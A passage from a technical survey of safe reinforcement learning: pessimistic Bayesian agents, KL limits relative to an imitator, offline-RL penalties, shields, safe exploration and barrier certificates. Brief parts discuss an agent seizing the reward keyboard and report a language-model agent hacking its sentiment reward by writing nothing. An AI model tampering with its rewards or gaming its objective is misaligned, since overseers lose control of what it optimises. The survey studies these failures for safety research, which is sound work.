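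Caution is necessary in this setting, because an agent that always commits on its first step, as many standard algorithms do, can have infinite expected regret if extreme inputs are common enough. But caution has limits. Suppose every input lies at a distance T from the centre, and committing always gives a reward of 1 in a good world but 1 − LT at that distance in a bad one. An agent that never commits loses T in the good world, and an agent that commits even once loses LT − 1 in the bad world. The central input is too far away to help, so the agent faces the Heaven or Hell problem again.

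Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that commits only within a trusted region around the centre, and only where it hasn't yet learned from experience that committing is harmful. Its regret grows more slowly than T when the inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, although the bound again worsens exponentially with dimension. Unlike the agents of Plaut and colleagues, which learn only from the mentor's answers, this one learns from its own bad outcomes, and the trusted region limits how bad those can be. The algorithm needs a safe way to stop at any moment, which a robot sliding towards the edge on ice doesn't have.

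### Safe behaviour without a model of the fall

An agent built on Plaut and colleagues' algorithm would stop at the edge of the dock without predicting a fall. It stores a list of situations with the mentor's action for each, and a set of weights over policies, but nothing about what happens after an action. Of the three missing pieces of hazard knowledge, it learns only part of the boundary, from the places where the mentor stopped. It doesn't learn the consequence, and only the mentor knows the valuation. If a spill on the floor forces it to either scrape a shelf or slide over the edge, it can't compare the two outcomes, so it can only ask for help or copy what the mentor did in the nearest familiar case.

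Kosoy's agent reasons about traps, but its designer had to include them in the list of hypotheses. Mentee also has world models, and Cohen and colleagues prove that its predictions converge to the truth for the mentor's actions and its own. If neither ever drives off the dock, the proof doesn't cover Mentee's predictions about doing so, which still depend on the prior.

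## Proofs that pessimism can prevent events with no precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), two of Mentee's designers, based a safety argument on an agent's dependence on its prior. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* defines an agent that plans for the worst outcome among the world models that remain plausible. The paper proves that a sufficiently pessimistic agent of this kind will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if nobody has described the event to it.

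### One step of the pessimistic agent

The agent starts with a countable set of world models, meaning a list that may be infinite but that someone could number 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each model takes the whole history of actions, observations and rewards, together with a proposed action, and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. Situations need not recur, and mistakes need not be reversible. Each model ν has a positive prior weight w(ν), and the weights add up to 1. One of the models, μ, is the true environment, but the agent doesn't know which. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. At each step the agent does the following:

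1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each model's prior weight by the probability that the model gave to the observations and rewards so far, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
2. It ranks the models by weight and collects them from the top until their total weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose.
3. For each possible policy, it finds the lowest value that any collected model predicts. A policy's value is a weighted average of its future rewards in which later rewards count for less. The agent selects the policy whose lowest value is highest.
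4. It decides whether to defer to its mentor. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor's policy at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates the value of following that mentor in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if the agent's worst-case value is zero.

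Suppose the warehouse robot gives a weight of 0.90 to a model in which the floor continues past the edge, 0.08 to a model in which the robot falls and gets no further reward, and 0.02 to all other models combined. The shortcut over the edge is worth 0.8 under the first model and 0 under the second. The route through the aisles is worth 0.6 under both. A robot that averaged over its models would value the shortcut at 0.72 or more and the aisles at 0.61 or less, so it would drive off the dock. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic robot collects both models because the first has a weight of only 0.90. The shortcut's worst-case value is then 0, so the robot takes the aisles. With β = 0.85, it would collect only the first model and drive off the dock.

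### A twin that the data cannot refute

In that example, the list included the model with the fall by assumption. Cohen and Hutter's theorem guarantees that the list contains such a model for a whole class of events. An event E is a set of histories, each followed by a particular action, such as "the robot is at the edge and drives forward". For any such E, we can build a twin of the true model μ, written μ_E, that makes the same predictions as μ until E happens and from then on predicts a reward of zero forever.

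As long as E has not happened, the two models have given the same probability to everything in the record. Bayes' rule therefore keeps the ratio of their weights at its starting value:

w(μ_E | history) = c_E × w(μ | history), where c_E = w(μ_E) / w(μ)

The same equality of likelihoods stopped a year of safe deliveries from revealing the drop. Here it is useful, because no number of safe deliveries can reduce the twin's weight relative to the truth's.

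The models that the agent leaves out of its top set together hold less than 1 − β of the weight, so the twin must be in the set if its weight is greater than 1 − β. When the twin is in the set, any policy whose next action causes E has a worst-case value of zero. If some other policy has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers it. If none does, the mentor chooses. The agent itself doesn't cause E in either case.

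The remaining risk is that unlucky data could reduce the weight of the true model, and the twin's weight along with it. Cohen and Hutter limit this risk with Doob's inequality, which applies to martingales, random quantities whose expected next value equals their current value. The inverse of the true model's weight, 1/w(μ | history), is a martingale, so the probability that the true model's weight ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. They compare this to betting. If the inequality were false, someone could make money on average by buying a share in the martingale and selling only when its price had risen by a factor of c.

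The twin stays in the set if the true model's weight always remains above (1 − β)/c_E. As a fraction of the starting weight w(μ), that threshold is (1 − β)/(c_E w(μ)), which is therefore also the largest possible probability of failure. This gives the result that Cohen and Hutter call the "Probably Respecting Precedent" theorem:

P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/(c_E w(μ))

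Here β is the share of belief that the top set must exceed, w(μ) is the prior weight of the true model, and c_E is the twin's prior weight divided by w(μ). So c_E w(μ) is the twin's prior weight.

### What the bound guarantees

If w(μ) is 0.1 and c_E is 0.01, the twin's prior weight is 0.001. With β = 0.9999, the probability of failure is at most 0.0001/0.001 = 0.1, so the theorem guarantees that the agent will respect the precedent with a probability of at least 90%. This guarantee covers the agent's whole lifetime, however long. With β = 0.95, the formula gives 1 − 50 = −49, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem gives a guarantee only if 1 − β is smaller than the twin's prior weight.

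The same 90% guarantee covers all events with a c_E of at least 0.01 at once, because all their twins stay in the set as long as the true model's weight stays high enough. But the prior can't give that much weight to many twins. If the true model has a prior weight of 0.1, at most 900 other models can have a weight of 0.001 or more. A common prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit in the program that computes it. If describing E takes 20 extra bits, c_E is about one in a million, and a 90% guarantee requires 1 − β to be about one in a hundred million.

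Cohen and Hutter consider the factor w(μ) a smaller problem than it looks. The mentor could choose the actions for an initial period, and the agent could start from the resulting weights, which would give the true model much more weight. Raising w(μ) from 0.1 to 0.9 in this way would improve the guarantee in the example from 90% to about 99%. But this period cannot raise c_E, because the safe record never changes the ratio between the twins' weights.

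The twin must also be on the agent's list, so Cohen and Hutter include every model that a program can run within chosen limits on time and memory. The twin's program runs the true model and checks at each step whether E has happened, so it stays within the limits if the check takes little enough time and memory. The theorem therefore covers any event that a program could detect that efficiently, including events that the designers cannot define and catastrophes that nobody would recognize immediately.

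### Matching the mentor

An agent could avoid every new event by doing nothing, so Cohen and Hutter also proved two results about performance. With probability 1, the long-run value of the agent's policy is at least that of the mentor's policy, and the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero. Both results assume that the true rewards never fall below some positive number and that the agent's list of mentor models includes the real mentor.

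The proof relies on the fact that all the models in the top set eventually make correct predictions about the consequences of the actions the agent takes. The agent's worst-case estimate of its own policy's value therefore approaches the true value. If the mentor's policy still looked better under some model that kept its weight, the agent would keep deferring to the mentor with a probability that did not shrink to zero. It would then learn the true value of the mentor's policy, and either adopt a policy as good or stop expecting the mentor's to be better.

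Cohen and Hutter wondered whether a more pessimistic agent becomes harder to tell apart from its mentor, and they found a counterexample. A mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5, so the mentor averages 0.75. To match that value at every late point in its life, the agent must choose heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever β is. Alternating between the two would fall short whenever the next choice is tails, because the larger rewards would come later and count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, alternation starting from tails is worth only about 0.74. An observer who suspects a small bias towards heads will, with probability 1, eventually become 99% certain of it. If the mentor made all the choices, this would happen with only a small probability.

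The observer's certainty is an event with no precedent, and a program can easily check for it. The two results imply that when β is close to 1, the event still happens, but the mentor usually makes the choice that completes it. The theorem limits what the agent's own last action does, so the agent may still bring about a situation in which the mentor takes the final step.

This matters most for the robot on ice. Suppose it is three metres from the edge and sliding straight towards it, and let E be "the wheels cross the edge". At the last moment every action leads to E, so the worst-case value is zero and the robot hands control to a mentor who can no longer stop it. The robot falls even though the theorem holds. To prevent the fall, E has to be defined as an earlier action, such as driving fast towards the edge on ice. That event also has a twin if a program can detect it from the robot's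 history, but a longer description generally means a smaller c_E. The problem doesn't arise for a locally avoidable catastrophe, because the last action determines whether it happens.

### What pessimism costs

Running this agent at full scale would mean updating and planning over all programs within generous limits, which is far beyond any computer. Cohen and Hutter say that the agent is tractable only with a very simple class of models. Both the safety theorem and the performance results require the true environment to be among the agent's models. The performance results also give no time frame, unlike the regret bounds that Plaut and colleagues proved for learners with a mentor.

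Ebtekar and Cohen later obtained a rate by a simpler method. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is a large number. The agent then maximizes ordinary expected value. Suppose L is 99 and a familiar plan earns 0.8 per step. A new plan with a 99% chance of earning 1 and a 1% chance of earning −99 has an expected value of zero, so the agent sticks with the familiar one. A mentor takes over whenever the best predicted value is −1 or lower, and also at random moments that become rarer over time. The number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows roughly as T^(2/3), where T is the total number of steps. But on the theorem's schedule, with a discount factor of 0.99, random handovers alone would keep a mentor in control about 70% of the time around step one million, and about a quarter of the time around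 step one billion.

Another drawback is that the agent avoids harmless novelties as well as dangerous ones. A twin model predicts zero reward forever after the first trip down a newly opened aisle, just as one does for the first trip over the edge, so a sufficiently pessimistic robot avoids both. The robot can use the aisle once the mentor has made the trip and the rewards have continued, because that observation refutes the twin.

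Cohen and Hutter hope that the agent would still outperform a human mentor. Their argument is informal and concerns an agent with β = 0.99. They ask how often people fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real, and hesitantly answer "very often". In the example above, where the twin has a prior weight of 0.001, β = 0.99 would guarantee nothing. Values of β that give strong guarantees also leave fewer patterns certain enough to exploit.

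The catastrophe in this theory comes entirely from the prior. Cohen and Hutter define the twin for the dock as leaving the observations unchanged and setting the rewards to zero, so it doesn't describe a fall. The prior therefore supplies a valuation and a boundary, but not the third missing piece of hazard knowledge, the consequence. The valuation is the same for every new event. The boundary is the limit of what has already happened, so it lies on the safe side of the real edge but also puts the unopened aisle out of bounds.

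In an informal discussion, Cohen and Hutter apply the same reasoning to an agent that might tamper with its own rewards. Suppose an operator types the rewards at a keyboard. In one of the agent's models, the reward is whatever number arrives from the keyboard, and in another it is the operator's satisfaction. The two models fit the same data until someone interferes with the keyboard. An agent that averaged over its models might seize the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent would value the seizure at the lower of the two predictions, which is presumably poor because the operator would not be satisfied. Cohen and Hutter say that this argument does not settle whether a pessimistic agent would tamper with its rewards.

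In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues use pessimism to check individual actions. They consider a set of theories of the world, one of which is correct. A majority vote among the theories can miss a danger that only the correct one predicts, but the highest estimate of harm is never lower than the correct estimate. Since some theories are more plausible than others, their method finds the theory with the largest product of plausibility and predicted harm, and uses its prediction as an upper limit on harm. They prove that this limit is eventually valid if the data are independent and come from one fixed distribution. The proof assumes that every theory predicts a different distribution of data, which excludes pairs like the floor and drop models when the data never include the edge. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's agent, their method also needs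 information about what counts as harm.

### Why staying close to an imitator may not be enough

A more common way to keep an agent cautious is to let it pursue reward while limiting how far its behaviour departs from that of a trusted policy. Chatbot developers do this when they train language models with reinforcement learning. Nobody can write down exactly what a trusted person would do, so developers keep the agent close to a model trained to imitate trusted people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that relying on an imitator instead of the trusted people themselves can remove the protection.

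KL divergence is the usual measure of how far an agent departs from a reference policy. It is the average, over the agent's own behaviour, of the logarithm of the ratio of that behaviour's probability under the agent's policy to its probability under the reference. If the agent sometimes does something that has zero probability under the reference, the divergence is infinite. Any finite limit on divergence from a trusted mentor would therefore exclude everything the mentor never does. An imitator of the mentor can't rule out those actions with certainty, so a limit on divergence from the imitator may allow them. Suppose the mentor never drives off the dock, but the imitator and the agent both do so with a probability of 0.5%. The imitator looks accurate because the mentor's divergence from it is about 0.005. The agent looks safe because its divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence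 from the mentor is infinite.

The main theorem in the same paper reverses the twin construction. For every model of the trusted person, a Bayesian imitator's list also includes a variant that acts identically until some event E happens and then does whatever earns the most reward. Until E happens, the demonstrations can't distinguish the two, so the variant keeps a fixed share of the original's weight. After E, an agent can switch to maximizing reward with only a one-time increase in divergence. The size of that increase depends on how long a description E and the agent's goal require, among other things, and does not grow with the length of the run. More demonstrations help only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

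The twins have opposite effects because the two agents combine their models differently. The pessimistic agent takes the minimum, so one model that predicts disaster can rule out an action, whereas the Bayesian imitator averages its models, so one reckless model can be enough to allow an action.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on the language model Mixtral-8x7B. They trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Mixtral wrote those replies and also served as the reference policy. The agent could diverge from this policy by a total of 10 or 20 nats (natural-log units) over each 256-token conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to write nothing, which led to empty student replies that each earned a neutral reward of 0.5. It used much of its allowance at the start to switch to silence, then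 stayed silent with almost no further divergence. With 10 nats, it made this switch only partially.

An allowance of 10 nats lets the agent switch to behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the reference. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers a student with silence in even that share of real conversations, so they think the agent was further from the human data than from the model of those data. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared transcripts and rated the untrained teacher above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. The result is bad but not catastrophic, and it leaves one step of the theory untested because silence was a simple strategy for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

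As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that is itself pessimistic. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns. These minima usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. Suppose three models give braking probabilities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.70, and give the rest to steering away. The imitator then brakes with probability 0.70, steers away with probability 0.10 and asks for help with probability 0.20. When the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would, so an agent that stays close to the imitator is at least as close to the person. The probability of asking for help goes to zero over time. Nobody has found a tractable version of this imitator, but Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble,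 a group of separately trained models, might stand in for the set of plausible models. They are reluctant to recommend this where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility.

### MOReL and MOPO

The best-known practical methods related to the pessimistic agent do rely on ensembles. They come from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data without taking further actions. Two groups published similar methods in May 2020.

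*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) first trains a world model on the records. It then divides all combinations of state and action into known ones, for which it can guarantee that the model's error is at most α, and unknown ones. The agent plans in an altered model in which every unknown combination leads to an extra state called HALT, where the agent stays forever and receives a large negative reward. The paper proves a limit on how far a policy's value in this altered model can exceed its true value, but the limit can be very loose. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and α is 0.01, the part of the limit that comes from model error is 198, while true values can range only from −100 to 100. With α = 0.0001, that part falls to about 2.

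In practice, nobody can calculate the model's true error where there is no data, so Kidambi and colleagues trained four neural networks from different starting points and called a combination unknown if their predictions differed by more than a threshold. MOReL obtained the best result on 12 of 20 data sets from simulated walking and running tasks. Planning with the unaltered model did about as well as several earlier methods at first, but its results often fell sharply after a few hundred rounds of training, as the agent learned to exploit the model's errors. An audit of such methods, *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), found that MOReL's released code had no HALT state and used a different penalty from the one in the paper. The experiments therefore don't directly test the method that the theorem describes.

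Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, use a gradual penalty in place of HALT. The agent maximizes

r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

where r is the predicted reward for action a in state s, u is an estimate of the model's error there, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalized return is at most its true return. A policy that looks good under the penalty is then at least that good in reality. The estimate that Yu and colleagues actually used was the largest standard deviation predicted by any network in an ensemble, and they say that it has no theoretical guarantee.

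The gradual penalty lets an agent cross a short stretch of unfamiliar territory when the predicted reward exceeds the penalty. In one test, the agent learned from records of a simulated two-legged runner and had to make it jump while running. MOPO scored about 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best episode in the records. This flexibility is a weakness when the agent must avoid a catastrophe, because a large enough predicted reward outweighs any finite penalty.

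Both methods also depend on the ensemble's uncertainty being high where its predictions are wrong. MOReL measures uncertainty by how far the networks' predictions differ, and MOPO by the standard deviations the networks predict. Four networks trained on the robot's deliveries might all predict that the floor continues past the edge, because they share the same architecture and data. MOReL would then treat the edge as known. If the networks also predicted small standard deviations there, MOPO's penalty would be small too. In Cohen and Hutter's theory, by contrast, the model that predicts disaster is in the set by construction. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that without reliable estimates of uncertainty outside the data, a policy may behave unpredictably in new situations.

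### Conservatism in 2025 and 2026

Penalties of this kind remain standard. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents MOPO's formula and MOReL's pessimistic model as the usual protection against "profitable transitions in unknown regions" that exist only in the model. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends imagined rollouts that reach an unreliable region, which is equivalent to using MOReL's absorbing state with a reward of zero instead of a large penalty. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty for training real robots, and other robotics researchers have had robots treat unfamiliar predictions as failures.

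Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, question whether the penalty is worthwhile. They start with a choice between two slot machines. The first pays out half the time, and all the recorded data come from it. An ensemble trained on these data is about ten times as uncertain about the second machine as about the first. With a strong enough penalty, the agent plays the first machine forever, even if the second is much better. An agent that maximizes its average return over the ensemble tries the second machine briefly and then keeps playing whichever pays more. If the second machine is worse, the agent loses a little reward during the trial.

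They then built a full method, NEUBAY, on the same principle and tested it on 33 data sets of simulated control tasks. It obtained the best average score to date on 7 of them. But its average score in each of four groups of tasks was below that of the best conservative method, narrowly in one group (80.1 against 83.6) and widely in another (28.8 against 64.9). On the 12 walking and running tasks in the first group, adding weak penalties to NEUBAY hardly changed the average, while the strongest lowered it from 80.1 to 57.4. But on one of those tasks, a penalty nearly doubled the score, from 54.2 to 105.8.

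NEUBAY still includes some caution, since it stops an imagined rollout when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the recorded data. Stricter thresholds, which stop rollouts earlier, made the results much worse, and the average on the same 12 tasks fell to 22.5 with the strictest one tested. When a rollout stops early, the agent has to estimate the rest of the return without the model, and those estimates tend to be too high.

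These scores measure average return in simulators, where an agent that falls loses some reward and then starts another episode. Ni and colleagues show that conservatism can waste opportunities under those conditions. An agent can try the second slot machine because a bad pull loses only one payout, but the robot would have to try driving over the edge. Their results also depend on the data. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 7 data sets with middling performance and moderately varied behaviour, but on only 3 of 15 with less varied behaviour. The robot's data from its year in the aisles, all collected under one policy, resemble the less varied sets.

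## Guarantees that rest on supplied safety rules and known safe states

A pessimistic robot avoids both the edge of the dock and a newly opened aisle because it can't distinguish them from its data. Many methods start with what the designers already know, such as which of the two is dangerous. The designers may write a rule that the robot must never break, identify places or behaviours that are certainly safe, or supply a test for unsafe states. The robot then has to learn everything else without an accident.

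### A game solved in advance

A shield checks each proposed action and replaces any it classifies as unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to compute a shield from a safety rule and an abstraction, both supplied by a person. The rule is written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. In this language, the operator G means "at every step from now on", so the rule for the dock could be G(not over the edge). The abstraction is a coarse model that sorts situations into finitely many classes and lists everything that could happen next for each class and action. It needs no probabilities or rewards and can omit anything irrelevant to the rule, but it must include everything relevant that the real environment can do.

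A computer then solves a game between the robot and its environment. On each turn the environment makes any move that the abstraction allows, and the robot picks an action. The robot loses if it ever breaks the rule. The computer starts with all states that satisfy the rule, removes those in which no action is certain to keep the robot inside the set, and repeats this until there are none left to remove. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the robot can stay safe forever whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in that region. It can either give the learner a list of allowed actions or check the learner's choice and replace it if it isn't allowed.

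One of the paper's examples is a 100-litre water tank. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and up to 1 litre flows out. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, and the tank must never fill up or run dry. The resulting shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and bring 94 litres to the limit. This threshold came from solving the game and was not written into the rule.

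Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the learner never breaks the rule, during training or afterwards, as long as the environment conforms to the abstraction. They also proved that the shield blocks an action only if taking it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction. If the real environment does something the abstraction excludes, the robot is treated as having won the game from then on, so the shield stops blocking anything.

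In their simulations, a shielded car learned to drive around a block without hitting a wall, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded learners also often learned faster. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a shield kept a submarine from running out of oxygen. The agent saw only the screen, but the shield read the depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator. A warehouse robot has to use its sensors to estimate the quantities its shield checks. Wang and colleagues imagine a robot whose internal state no longer represents a hidden obstacle, so its world model predicts a clear path. A shield that relied on the same internal state would let the robot keep driving.

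### A dry-floor shield on a wet floor

Suppose the warehouse robot approaches the edge at 2 m/s with a tall load. On a dry floor it brakes at 1 m/s², gently enough to keep the load upright. Its stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a is the braking rate, so it needs 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres. On a wet, greasy floor the wheels grip only well enough to brake at 0.5 m/s², and the robot needs 4 metres.

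If the abstraction describes only the dry floor, the shield lets the robot keep its speed until it is 2 metres from the edge. On the wet floor, the robot starts braking there and goes over the edge at about 1.4 metres per second. The rule is correct and the computer solves the game correctly, but the abstraction leaves out the wet floor. An engineer could allow for any braking rate between 0.5 and 1 m/s². The shield would then make the robot start braking 4 metres from the edge on every floor, which wastes some time on dry days. It would still fail if spilled oil halved the grip again, since the robot would then need 8 metres.

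Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for such a model the main downside of their approach. They argue it is unavoidable, because a shield can't identify which actions to block without some approximate model of when each action is unsafe.

In this example, though, the missing fact is a braking rate, which the robot can measure safely in any aisle. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns this kind of fact from data. It estimates a set of possible transition probabilities from samples and builds a shield for the worst case in the set. The shield is safe in the true environment with high confidence, and in experiments agents earned more reward under it as the number of samples grew. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the abstraction automatically from a simulator, so the user doesn't have to write or inspect it. In one of its examples,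 an agent must avoid lava while crossing tiles on which it slips with probability 0.1. Someone still had to build both the lava and the slipping into the simulator.

### Expanding a known safe region

A shield requires designers who know what is dangerous. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, need designers who know at least one safe place to start. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes that every state has a safety value, which must never fall below a threshold h. The agent knows where each action leads but can measure the safety value only at states it visits, and only with some noise. It also knows L, the most that the value can change per metre. Let l(s′) be the lowest value at state s′ that is consistent with the measurements. Another state s is then safe if

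l(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h

where d(s, s′) is the distance between the two states.

With a threshold of 0 and a maximum slope of 0.5 per metre, a point with a safety value of 0.8 certifies every point within 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 metres. The robot can drive that far and measure again. Suppose the value actually falls by only 0.1 per metre, so the danger begins 8 metres away. After 1.6 metres the robot measures 0.64, which certifies another 1.28 metres. Each move covers a fifth of the remaining distance, so the robot keeps getting closer to the boundary without crossing it.

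The safety proof works by induction. If every state certified so far is safe, the inequality guarantees that newly certified states are safe too. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) proves the safety of a more recent algorithm in the same way. In both cases, the probability that every step is safe is at least 1 − δ, where the designers choose δ to allow for misleading measurements.

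SafeMDP enters a state only if it can get there safely and has a safe way back, because a state can be safe in itself and still be a dead end. Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a digital map of 120 by 70 metres of Martian terrain, where a simulated rover had to avoid slopes too steep to climb. The area included a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater. A version without the return requirement soon got stuck, and one that ignored the slopes crossed the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe climb.

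This experiment tested the idea more than the theorem. SafeMDP decided which slopes were safe using the confidence intervals of a Gaussian process instead of the distance rule. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts values at unvisited places from nearby measurements and estimates how uncertain those predictions are. The intervals were narrower than the theorem requires, and the researchers had to tune the model to get both safety and useful exploration.

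Like local generalization, the distance rule works badly at sharp edges. Suppose the safety value is the height of the floor, the largest acceptable drop is 5 cm, and the floor falls by 1 metre over a distance of 5 cm. L is then 20 metres of height per metre travelled, and a measurement on the level floor certifies only the next 2.5 millimetres. The distance to the nearest drop would be a better safety value, since it changes by at most 1 metre per metre travelled, but the robot would need a sensor that detects drops.

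### Learning the dynamics as well

SafeMDP assumes that the agent knows in advance where each action leads. *ActSafe* (2024), by As, Sukhija and colleagues, drops this assumption. Its agent starts with a set of safe policies and a function that assigns a penalty to unsafe behaviour. It learns a range of plausible world models and counts a policy as safe if the policy's expected total penalty stays within a limit even under the worst of them. It first runs the safe policies whose outcomes it can predict least well. The new data narrow the range of plausible models, so more policies qualify as safe. After a set number of episodes, the agent switches to maximizing reward. As and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs stays within the limit.

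A budget for expected cost does not rule out a catastrophe. If a fall has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01 per episode, the guarantee allows an average of one fall in a hundred episodes. The budget can't be zero, because the theorem assumes normally distributed noise, which gives every policy a tiny chance of reaching an unsafe state.

With Gaussian processes as its world models, ActSafe incurred no penalties for unsafe behaviour while learning about a simulated pendulum and a pole on a cart. A version that planned with only the average prediction did incur penalties. For tasks with camera images, ActSafe used neural networks, which As and colleagues consider impractical to keep safe from a random start without prior knowledge. Every agent was therefore allowed to behave unsafely without penalty while it collected its first 200,000 steps of data. Afterwards, ActSafe broke the safety limits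 much less than its competitors. An agent that must never cause a catastrophe would have to do this warm-up in a simulator or somewhere accidents are harmless.

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) instead start with a cautious policy obtained from a simulator or old data. At each step, their agent, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy. If the total reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over. With a budget of 0.10 and a cost so far of 0.02, the agent may take the action if the estimate is 0.05 but not if it is 0.09. In training, each imagined rollout ends when the cautious policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of that policy's remaining reward. It therefore learns to avoid takeovers when it can safely get more reward by itself.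 Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, SOOPER stays within the budget in every episode and its average regret per episode shrinks to zero.

They also trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, the measured cost stayed within the limit, and the car's final reward was about twice that of the cautious policy. Hitting a tyre does little damage, so a limit on total cost suits this test better than it suits the dock. Wendl and colleagues leave open the harder problems of limiting the probability of entering particular states and learning from one continuous run without resets.

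*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) comes closer to what the dock requires. The agent's trajectory must satisfy constraints on individual states and lead back to a known safe set under every plausible model. Within those limits, the agent heads for states where it expects to learn. Either the trajectory goes as well as predicted, or the agent uses the prediction error to improve its model.

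### A supplied test for unsafe states

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, require designers to supply only a test that recognizes unsafe states, such as a walking robot having fallen over. They don't require a safe policy or a safe region. The agent learns a world model and trains in a modified version of it, where any state the test flags as unsafe becomes a trap with a reward of −C on every later step.

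The penalty C must be large enough to outweigh any reward that the agent could collect before the violation. Thomas and colleagues call a state irrecoverable if it passes the test but a violation has become inevitable, as can happen on the icy dock. They assume that the violation then follows within H steps. An unsafe action then earns at most the maximum reward r_max for H steps and −C per step after that. After a safe action, the agent can earn at least the minimum reward r_min forever. Comparing the two discounted totals shows that the safe action is always better if

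C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

where γ is the discount factor.

On the greasy floor, the robot could take up to 4 seconds to reach the edge after passing the point of no return. If it makes ten decisions per second, H is 40. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, C must exceed about 0.5. If the delay were 500 steps, C would have to exceed about 150.

Setting the penalty is therefore easy when violations follow quickly, and the hard part is learning the world model. The theorem for learned models assumes that the model predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and that the agent plans for the worst of them. Thomas and colleagues instead tested a program that averages over an ensemble of networks, because planning for the worst case seemed to make the agent too cautious to explore.

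In four simulated walking and running tasks, this agent earned at least as much reward as several safe-learning methods without a world model, with far fewer violations. It still had some violations. It collected its first data by acting at random, and increasing C reduced the number of violations but slowed learning.

If the world model wrongly predicts that the floor continues past the edge, a test for whether the robot has tipped over will miss a plan that takes it over the edge. A test for whether the robot's position is past the edge still catches the plan, because the model predicts the position correctly. A supplied boundary can therefore make up for a model that fails to predict the consequence of crossing it.

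### Barrier certificates

Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, aimed for no violations at all. They start with a set of unsafe states specified by the user and a policy that is safe but earns almost nothing. They then look for a barrier certificate, a function h of the state with three properties:

1. It is at least zero at the start.
2. It is negative in every unsafe state.
3. If it is at least zero now, it will be at least zero at the next step, for every next state that the world model considers possible.

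If the world model's set of possible next states always includes the true one, a system that starts with h at or above zero can never reach an unsafe state.

For the dock, an engineer could write the certificate by hand as the distance to the edge minus the stopping distance, h = x − v²/(2a). At 3 metres from the edge and 2 metres per second, h is 1 on the dry floor and −1 on the greasy one. Such a formula is hard to find for more complicated machines, so Luo and Ma's program, CRABS, trains a neural network to serve as h. CRABS searches for states where the third property fails and corrects the network there. To explore, it samples several actions and takes one whose predicted outcomes all stay in the certified region. If there is none, it uses a policy it has already certified. The new data make the world model more accurate, which lets the certified region grow.

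Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four simulated tasks with a pendulum or a pole on a cart. In three of them, the best policies come close to the safety limit. CRABS had no violations in any of its four training runs per task, while the four other methods had many. Even on a simple pendulum task, earlier safe-learning methods needed at least 80 unsafe trajectories. Two of the other methods had also received 40,000 steps of earlier data, and the unsafe trajectories in that data didn't count towards their totals. On two tasks, an ordinary learner that ignored safety earned the most reward.

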